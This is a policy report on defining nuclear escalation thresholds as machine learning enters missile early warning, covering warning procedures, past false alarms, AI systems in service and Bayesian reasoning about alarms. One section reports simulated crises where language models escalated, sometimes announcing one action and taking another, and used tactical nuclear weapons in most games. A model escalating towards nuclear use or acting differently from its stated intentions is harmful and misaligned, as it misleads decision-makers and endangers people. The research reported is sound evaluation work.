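# Defining the threshold for nuclear escalation when AI feeds early warning

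## What nuclear thresholds, early warning and arms control are

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Early warning consists of the satellites, radars, software and people that detect and assess a possible attack. A state needs it to learn of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. For decades the software has mostly followed rules written by engineers. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, is now entering the process. Diplomats therefore face the new drafting problem of whether states could agree on a definition of the point at which a warning may lead towards the use of nuclear weapons.

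The problem is hard even to state, because people in this field use the word "threshold" for at least four different things.

### Escalation

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict past what one or more parties "perceives to be a critical threshold", ending in the use of nuclear weapons. The threshold depends on the judgement of the government that might fire, so a rival can cross it without knowing where it was.

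The definition fits early warning slightly awkwardly because it starts from a conventional war, whereas a sensor can malfunction in peacetime. The SIPRI researchers list a malfunctioning early-warning system among the possible triggers, so they evidently mean to include this case. But a treaty that used their wording would have to change the opening to cover peacetime.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For instance, a government that believes a nuclear attack is imminent may decide to strike first. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but doesn't foresee that the act crosses a rival's threshold. A common cause is entanglement, the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional missions. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, so an enemy might disable one to win a conventional battle, and the United States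 might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear strike. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. These terms predate concern about AI. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, used them, according to a notice in Small Wars Journal.

A launch in response to a false alarm is hard to place among these. The leader who orders it intends to launch, but it counts as accidental because the order rests on a mistake. A ban on unauthorised launches would not cover it, since the order is authorised, and a ban on striking first might not prevent it, since the leader believes that the other side has already struck.

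### Four meanings of "threshold"

The detection threshold is the sensor reading or model score above which a system reports a possible attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Rana Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Somebody has to set the probability at which the software reports an object. With a hypothetical threshold of 50 per cent, operators would see many false tracks, while at 99 per cent the software might discard a real missile.

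An alert step is a fixed stage in a state's procedure that a warning can trigger. One example is calling an assessment conference, in which officers discuss whether a warning is credible. The step does not commit anyone to firing a weapon.

The use threshold is the set of circumstances in which a state would use nuclear weapons. China declares that it would use them only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep the option of using them first. SIPRI lists such declarations among the factors that shape the threshold, along with the structure of a state's forces, its command arrangements, how ready it keeps its weapons and its doctrine on using them.

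An agreed limit is one that two or more states have accepted in a treaty, declaration or other shared text. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, was the best-known recent example. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

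A text that settles one of these can leave the others unsettled. New START limited how many warheads the two countries could deploy but contained no rule about what evidence would justify launching one. An engineer who lowers the score at which software flags a track does not change doctrine or breach a treaty, but duty officers may have to join more conferences as a result. China's pledge sets the use threshold at a nuclear attack but does not settle how a government establishes that an attack has happened. If a state with such a pledge launched on a false warning, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it had kept its pledge.

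### Early warning and command

Early warning involves detecting a launch and deciding whether it is a threat. Rockets carrying satellites and rockets carrying warheads both produce a hot plume over the launch site, so detecting a launch is not enough to identify a threat. Agahi argues that an assessor also needs the political and military context, which an AI system may lack.

Warnings reach leaders through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). American doctrine distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general Jack Shanahan (2025) complains that people often conflate the two. NC2 is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear operations. Its five functions are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision.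 NC3 consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to perform these functions. Early warning mostly serves the monitoring function.

The distinction matters when writing a rule. A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use, such as the one Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, concerns who exercises authority. It does not settle what software may run in the equipment that informs the decision, and Shanahan fears that AI there will give leaders false confidence in what they know. A rule about NC3 would cover more, but it would have to define which systems it applies to. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many sensors and networks outside NC3 feed into it or could.

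How much a warning matters depends on what a state plans to do with it. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before its warheads arrive. This can compress the whole process into minutes, whereas leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios. A state that plans to absorb an attack before replying can survive a false alarm because it will see that no warheads arrive, but a state that launches on warning acts before it can make that check. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have even less time because their missiles travel a shorter distance.

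### What counts as AI in a warning system

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) report that missile early warning relies on rule-based software. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passes the result to human operators, who validate it. Engineers write the rules themselves. For example, a rule might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a specified brightness and follows a specified kind of path. An inspector can read such a rule, even if it is a bad one.

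A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from examples instead of having a person write it. Engineers give the program many examples labelled "missile" or "not missile", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels well enough. The program then gives each new object a score, and the detection threshold is a cut-off on that score. Deep learning does the same with many layers of computation, which helps with complicated patterns but makes it harder to trace how an input produced its score.

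Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and they connect this preference with determinism, the property that the same input always produces the same output. Determinism does not make a system's reasoning transparent. A trained classifier whose internal numbers no longer change can return the same score for the same reading every time, but nobody could explain that score in plain words. The primer also describes expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, as both deterministic and improving with experience. A system can be deterministic between updates and improve when it is updated, so a treaty would have to specify whether the software may change after an inspection.

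Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on large bodies of text and produce text in reply to a request. They are most likely to be used in decision-support systems, software that summarises a situation, assesses it or recommends options to a human who decides. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since, which weakens that argument. He also worries that a leader may not know that a model shaped the assessment they are using, a concern that applies however good the model is. He wants officials to disclose any such use.

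The amount of AI already in nuclear systems depends on which of these a writer counts. Mishra and Reiner hold that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Shanahan, writing in the same month, found no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Both statements can be true only if Shanahan uses "AI" more narrowly. By September 2026, Isabelle Williams was writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI had begun to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. An agreement that used the term "AI" without defining it would let each signatory choose a definition under which it already complied.

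### Arms control and confidence-building

Binding arms control places legal limits on weapons or on what states may do with them, usually with some means of checking compliance. Besides capping weapons, New START gave each side regular information about the other's forces and a standing commission in which to raise complaints. A Nuclear Threat Initiative fact sheet treats the loss of that information and that channel as a danger in itself, because planners who know less assume the worst.

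A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that reduces secrecy or eases communication between rivals without limiting weapons. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. Political declarations are looser still. In January 2022, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) affirmed in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022) that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," but this did not bind them to any particular act.

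An arms control commitment can be precise without being legally binding. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that in September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing New START's central caps for a year after the treaty ended, but without verification. The caps were exact numbers, but no treaty would have bound Russia to them. A treaty can also contain a phrase so vague that no conduct would violate it.

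President Donald Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but nothing came of it. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest arsenals with no binding caps for the first time in decades. In May the members of the NPT, the treaty under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers undertake to pursue disarmament, ended their five-yearly review conference without a consensus document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Libby Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president gave wording about Iran as a very important reason, and that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The first draft referred to human control over nuclear weapons and to interference in command and control. The last had dropped both, along with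 a successor to New START, but had fuller passages on crisis communications and voluntary measures against miscalculation, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The full text of their declaration, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions neither AI nor early warning. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin said nobody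 would be forced to comply.

Observers disagree about the value of such talks. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the same three countries, with France and Britain, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Researchers at Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania institute, doubt that Cold War treaty-making can work among three nuclear peers but think agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects. They argue that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and that it could cite the partly public testing standards that already exist for commercial AI. These are reasons to try, but they don't show that Beijing, Moscow or Washington would accept any particular wording.

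The drafter of that wording must first decide which threshold to define. A rule about the detection threshold concerns software, one about an alert step concerns procedure, and one about the use threshold concerns doctrine. The drafter must then choose a form. A treaty or declaration could reserve the launch decision for humans, cap the risk of an accidental launch, or oblige states to notify and consult one another. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A safeguard reassures a rival only if the rival can tell that it is in place. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot detect the score at which another state's software raises an alarm, so a drafter who regulates that score must also find a way for each side to show the other where it is set.

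## How a missile warning reaches a leader and where AI enters

The detection threshold comes near the start of a process that lasts half an hour at most. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of that process during a Russian missile attack on the United States, from the first rocket plume to the first explosion. Bruce Blair was a US missile launch officer who became a critic of launch on warning. His account is unofficial and the government keeps the real procedures secret, so the times are estimates.

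### From launch to decision

| Minutes after launch | What happens in Blair's timeline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot plume and send the data to warning teams at several command centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
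| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
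| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

The satellites detect heat from a ballistic missile's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. After that the missile coasts without a plume, so ground radars have to find the missile itself. The United States has warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, among other places. Satellites and radars together satisfy the two-sensor rule, which calls for confirming an attack with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. For example, sunlight that sets off an infrared sensor will not produce a radar echo.

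In Blair's timeline, however, the president's briefing starts before the radars have confirmed anything. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, likewise suggests that a report from the main infrared satellites might be enough by itself to wake the president. So evidently not every alert step requires two sensors. A treaty that required two sensors before anyone told the president would change American practice, whereas one that required them before a launch order might only put in writing what the United States already intends. Even the launch-order requirement could be harder to meet for a missile coming from the south, because the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia.

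A 2011 instruction from Strategic Command gives a closer view of the warning teams' work. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, goes through it point by point and cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced it. It divides warning into three roles:

- Detection is picking out a launch from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare.
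- Discrimination is working out, from features such as the missile's direction and location, whether it threatens US interests.
- Notification is passing the result to command centres.

According to the instruction, each role involves a trade-off with the rate of false reports, which is adjustable but can never fall to zero.

Strategic Command had settled that trade-off in two ways. Warning of an attack on North America had to be unambiguous. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders had adopted "assured" warning, which means sending the fastest possible report and accepting more false ones. Satellites feed both kinds of warning. A treaty that regulated "the detection threshold" of the United States would therefore have to specify which kind of warning it meant, and a missile fired at an American base by a nuclear-armed neighbour could plausibly fall under either.

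In the 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the lowest alert step was the Missile Display Conference, a call between the Pentagon's command centre, the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces, and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers held these calls routinely when another country launched a missile, and NORAD's duty director told the others whether it was a threat. If the launch might be a threat, they moved up to a Threat Assessment Conference. The next step was a Missile Attack Conference. The 2011 instruction refers instead to National Event and National Threat conferences. An agreement that attached duties to a conference by name could lose its meaning when a government reorganised its calls, so a drafter would do better to describe the step's purpose.

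Blair's timeline leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) similarly estimates less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, according to Blair, and those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says a new president learns at the first nuclear briefing that nobody can countermand a launch order if the alarm proves false.

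Some attacks would leave less time than this. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental missiles but only minutes for some missiles launched from submarines. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from off the coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight.

### What is known of Russia and China

No comparably detailed public timeline exists for Russia or China. Published accounts of the Russian system describe infrared satellites and large ground radars that report to a central command post. The command post can alert three people who have nuclear briefcases: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Land-based missiles take about the same time to fly between the United States and Russia in either direction, so a Russian president probably has no more time than an American one.

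China long planned to absorb an attack and reply later, which made fast warning less urgent, but this is changing. The Arms Control Association reports that a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 listed strategic early warning among the capabilities the country is improving. The US Defense Department's 2025 report on China's armed forces described satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Those times would match the opening of Blair's American timeline. The public record doesn't show what Chinese officers do once the alert arrives. A drafter who models a text on the American steps may therefore produce one that doesn't fit Beijing's or Moscow's procedure, or that either government can interpret to suit itself.

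### How far four false alarms climbed

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The false warning came from a training tape whose contents had reached the live warning system. Six minutes later, satellites had still not confirmed an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's flying command post took off without him. Officers had convened a Threat Assessment Conference, but Hays notes that they never moved up to a Missile Attack Conference.

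The next alarm came on 3 June 1980, when displays at the bomber headquarters and then at the Pentagon showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Officers again held a Threat Assessment Conference, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensor sites had detected nothing, so the officers stood the forces down. Three days later the same thing happened. Engineers traced both alarms to a failed chip in a communications computer, which had put other digits into a message field that should have contained zeros. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

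The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began when a satellite sensor registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, as NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* recounts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm before he could be certain. He later explained that five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, that he didn't trust the new satellite system and that the ground radars showed nothing. His judgement stopped the alarm, which on most accounts went no higher than the officers he reported to.

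On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. On radar, it resembled a missile fired by an American submarine. Of the four alarms, this one reached the highest level of command. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes of detecting the rocket, the crews had tracked it far enough to see that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Some specialists doubt that Russian leaders were ever close to ordering a launch.

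Strategic Command's three roles help sort these cases. Detection failed in 1983. In 1995 the radar detected the rocket correctly, but discrimination failed. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers and communication links between the sensors and the officers, while the sensors worked properly.

American officers had other scares in the same years. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, which led to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in the north-west Pacific. This was not unusual, but the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a declassified report published by the National Security Archive, the bomber force changed its readiness at 21:30, and at 21:32 another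 Threat Assessment Conference began and the president's command plane started to roll. Five minutes later, officers established that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, and ended the call.

In that case the bomber force reacted two minutes before the conference meant to decide whether there was a threat. In 1979, too, crews and aircraft moved while officers were still assessing the warning. If Soviet intelligence had noticed, it would have seen American forces preparing for war for no reason Moscow knew of. An agreed limit that covered only the conference would miss these precautions, which can alarm a rival by themselves.

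### AI in service, on trial and on order

The clearest claim that American missile warning already uses machine learning comes from a contractor, SciTec. It wrote the processing software for FORGE, a programme to replace the ground software that handles data from infrared warning satellites. The US Space Force accepted a new version on 23 September 2025 for the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. SciTec (2025) announced that it was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning machine learning at every layer. One of its directors said this made the system far more sensitive and able to detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

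Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, promised greater accuracy and faster detection in its own statement but did not mention AI. A contractor has a commercial reason to advertise AI, and a nuclear-armed state may prefer not to discuss it. Neither announcement shows how much of the software uses machine learning.

If SciTec's description is right, it is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's view, published that same month, that there was no evidence of any state intending to put AI directly into NC3, because American policy counts detecting and assessing an attack as a function of NC3. SciTec also said that it can now deliver improvements continuously into the working system, whereas the 2011 instruction relied on strict control of designs and procedures, with review boards to oversee changes. Hays reports a wider version of this tension, in which engineers certify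 the existing warning satellites for nuclear use through a rigorous process built around closed systems, while the Pentagon is fielding newer networks that may feed NC3 without such certification.

NORAD has its own AI tool, called Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner report that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. These data used to stay in separate systems, and operators can now assess threats faster.

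Northrop Grumman's machine-learning filter for false missile tracks has the best published test results. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. Operators had to dismiss the false tracks, almost none of which became a report of an attack. The filter examines dozens of features of each track as the data arrive. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events.

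This is a good result, but it would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. It is also weaker evidence about missed missiles than it looks. If the trial had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, only about 80 of the 100,000 came from real events, and the Space Force already knew about all of those events. A new type of missile, or one flown in an unusual way, would be a harder test. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software was due to start operating in 2025. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did.

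Other uses are still proposals. According to Agahi, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. The Space Systems Command has suggested an application that would help a warning unit instantly identify the type of missile it is tracking. Planners also expect AI to speed up detection and tracking in Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration wants to build, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025).

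The most ambitious plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for bids that closed on 24 September 2026, the unit asks for software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, attributes events to particular actors, predicts threatening behaviour and issues alerts with confidence scores. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and preferably two. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects the project with missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The call does not mention nuclear decisions. But a warning team may have to assess the same missile that a defence crew wants to shoot down, and the call does not require the two uses to be kept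 separate.

Its wording on human involvement is loose. The alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In the first, a person has to approve each step; in the second, a person supervises and can intervene; and in the third, the software passes its result straight to another machine. A buyer could switch the same product from one to another, perhaps by changing a setting. But the unit also wants much the same things an inspector would ask for. The software should show its reasoning and record where its data came from, and it should come with documents that let the government evaluate the models and their training data.

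Public evidence is thinnest for systems that would summarise a crisis for a leader or recommend a response. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command intended to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop, but he did not describe a product. No nuclear-armed state has publicly announced a system that recommends nuclear options to its leader.

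### Better information and more time?

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* argues that software could save time by analyzing large volumes of satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can. Hays adds that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more people. That would be valuable because advisers easily miss the call.

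In Blair's timeline, three minutes pass between detection and the first confidence report, so software that made this assessment instantly would give the president at most ten minutes instead of seven. Much of the remaining delay comes from finding people, connecting calls and briefing the president, which faster data processing does not shorten. Cutting a display delay from five seconds to two would hardly matter to a president with minutes to decide, although it may matter a great deal to a crew aiming an interceptor.

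AI also cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below the radar's horizon. If the satellite assessment came three minutes earlier, the president would get the warning three minutes earlier, but radar confirmation would come at the same time. The extra minutes would come before that confirmation, when the evidence is weakest. They would help a president who used them to wait for the radar, but could hurt one who felt pressed to act on the first report.

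Past false alarms had different causes, and filtering out false tracks would not have addressed all of them. It might well have caught the 1983 error, if the model had been trained on many examples of sunlit cloud. In 1979 the training tape simulated a Soviet attack, so software designed to detect signs of an attack might have found them. The 1980 fault lay downstream of the sensors, where a filter on satellite tracks would have had nothing to correct. A program that monitored equipment for malfunctions could have helped, which is a reason to take Agahi's proposal for spotting faulty sensors seriously, provided that it covers communication links too. In 1995 the crews needed a message that their own government already had, and either better data fusion or a more reliable telephone call might have got it to them.

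Fusing satellite and radar data in one model can weaken the two-sensor rule, which works because the two sensors can fail separately. If the model gives the operator a single confidence score, an error in the model can affect everything the operator sees, and the score may hide a disagreement between the sensors. Hays therefore wants fusion software to preserve the separate indications from independent sensors. A drafter could require that operators always be able to see what each sensor type reported by itself.

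Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before he retired, accepts that AI could improve early warning but thinks that faster nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. He later broadened this concern in a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan 2026), arguing that the gravest danger may come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts in the world on people's behalf and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over weapons.

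Shanahan's earlier article describes how an error in one model can pass into others that use its output, and how a small mistake in a remote system can grow by the time it reaches a decision-maker. Some of these systems will be outside NC3, in conventional intelligence or surveillance, where nobody applies nuclear standards. Adversaries can also target the inputs. Shanahan mentions faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation meant to distort the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war. People who are short of time are also more likely to accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

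Agahi draws evidence from conventional war. During the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the process. She cites the strike of 28 February on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, to illustrate the danger of relying on assessments that nobody has adequately verified. The comparison is limited because an attacker choosing targets can usually wait another day to check, while a warning team has no control over when a missile arrives. But if people skip checks when they have time, it is hard to be confident that they will make them in four minutes.

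Both sides could be right about different systems. A filter that removes spurious tracks before an operator sees them has a narrow task, and engineers can measure its errors against recorded launches. A system that predicts an enemy's behaviour or summarises a crisis can't be checked this way, because nobody has records of nuclear attacks to test it on. The case for AI is therefore strongest at the sensor, and Shanahan's objection is stronger for software closer to the president. An agreement that treated all "AI in early warning" alike would probably ban useful applications or permit reckless ones.

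### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models as leaders in nuclear crises, but not as warning officers. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a language model play the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from sending messages and negotiating to a full nuclear attack. They ran the game with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and with three openings: an invasion, a cyberattack and a calm start.

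All five models escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict, and sometimes when the scenario started calmly. Nuclear attacks were rare and were most common with a version of GPT-4 that had not had the additional training to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Every model in the study is long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns altogether. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95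 per cent of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave its opponent everything the opponent wanted, even when losing.

These numbers don't show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and how often players reach the nuclear rungs depends on the scenarios and on which rungs the ladder includes. The models had nothing to lose and may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Payne's games also included accidents, in which an action turned out more violent than the model had chosen, so opponents had a more violent action to respond to.

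One of his findings does bear on early warning. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A missile warning always comes with a deadline, so an evaluation that tested a decision-support system only on slow crises could miss how it behaves under time pressure, which matters most.

Neither study tested early warning. The models received no sensor data and had no false alarm to recognise, and no human decided whether to take their advice. A closer test would give experienced officers simulated warnings, and only some of them a model's assessment. The warnings would include both attacks and false alarms like those of 1979 and 1983. Researchers could then count how often the model recognised a false alarm, and how often its mistakes misled officers who would otherwise have recognised one.

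## How sure a warning must be before anyone acts on it

Two numbers describe how well a warning system performs, whether it consists of officers, software or both. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without an attack in which an alarm goes off. Lowering the detection threshold raises both rates. Only better sensors or better software can improve one rate without worsening the other.

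One way to choose the threshold is to cap the false-alarm rate and then catch as many real events as the cap allows. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this with software that warns drivers about hazards they cannot see. With false alarms capped at 1 per cent of short time windows, the software raised 58 per hour of safe driving, and at 5 per cent it raised 262. The test had only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, so the figure of 58 is based on six actual alarms, but it shows that a low percentage can mean about one false alarm a minute. A treaty that capped the false-alarm rate would have to specify how long each period lasts. One false alarm in 10,000 periods means about five a year if a period lasts ten minutes, and one in 27 years if it lasts a day.

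### What an alarm proves

Neither number gives the probability that an alarm is real. That also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds of attack after an alarm = (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate) × odds of attack before it

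The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely an alarm is during an attack than in a quiet period. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe apply this form of the rule to attack warning in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*.

Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 quiet periods, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. If the chance of an attack in any one period is 1 in 1,000,000, the odds of an attack after an alarm are about 0.0099, which is a probability of about 1 per cent. If a grave crisis has raised the chance before the alarm to 1 in 1,000, the probability after the same alarm is about 91 per cent.

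Most people find the first result surprising because they focus on the low false-alarm rate and forget how rare attacks are. Engineers make the same mistake. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a program for detecting malicious computer commands that, for this reason, produced far more false positives than its developers expected.

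The prior is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody can calculate it from the frequency of past nuclear missile attacks, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that with so little evidence "the figures may be fuzzy". In the example, if the prior were known only to lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, the probability of an attack after an alarm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent.

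NORAD once used a rough rule to judge warnings, according to an account by Blair cited in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). The rule gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts believed about the enemy's intentions. If any two of the three indicated an attack, that justified a high-confidence report. In a severe crisis the intelligence was already positive, so one sensor was enough. Officers also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis they were prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

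Bayes' rule supports giving some weight to a crisis when judging a warning, but each side's precautions are part of the other's evidence. If one government disperses its bombers after a false alarm, its rival has reason to raise its own prior probability that an attack is coming. The rival's next false alarm will then look more convincing, even though no sensor has changed.

Silence can also be evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) reconstructs the days before Pearl Harbor and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which American analysts misread. That silence pointed towards an attack, whereas silence during a missile warning usually points away from one. If a second sensor with the same hit rate should have detected the missiles and reports nothing, the 91 per cent probability of an attack in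 the crisis example falls to about 9 per cent. Officers can draw this inference only if they know the second sensor is working, so an early-warning system needs a reliable way to distinguish a sensor that has nothing to detect from one that has failed.

### When a second sensor adds little

The two-sensor rule makes a warning much more reliable if the sensors make their mistakes independently. If the invented system had a second sensor with the same rates and both reported an attack, the likelihood ratios would multiply, and the peacetime probability of an attack would rise from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

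If the second sensor tends to repeat the first one's false alarms, most of this benefit disappears:

| How often the second sensor also gives an alarm when the first gives a false one | Probability of attack when both report one (prior of 1 in 1,000,000) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |

Every sensor in the table has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, so testing each one separately would not reveal that agreement between the pair in the last row is almost worthless as evidence.

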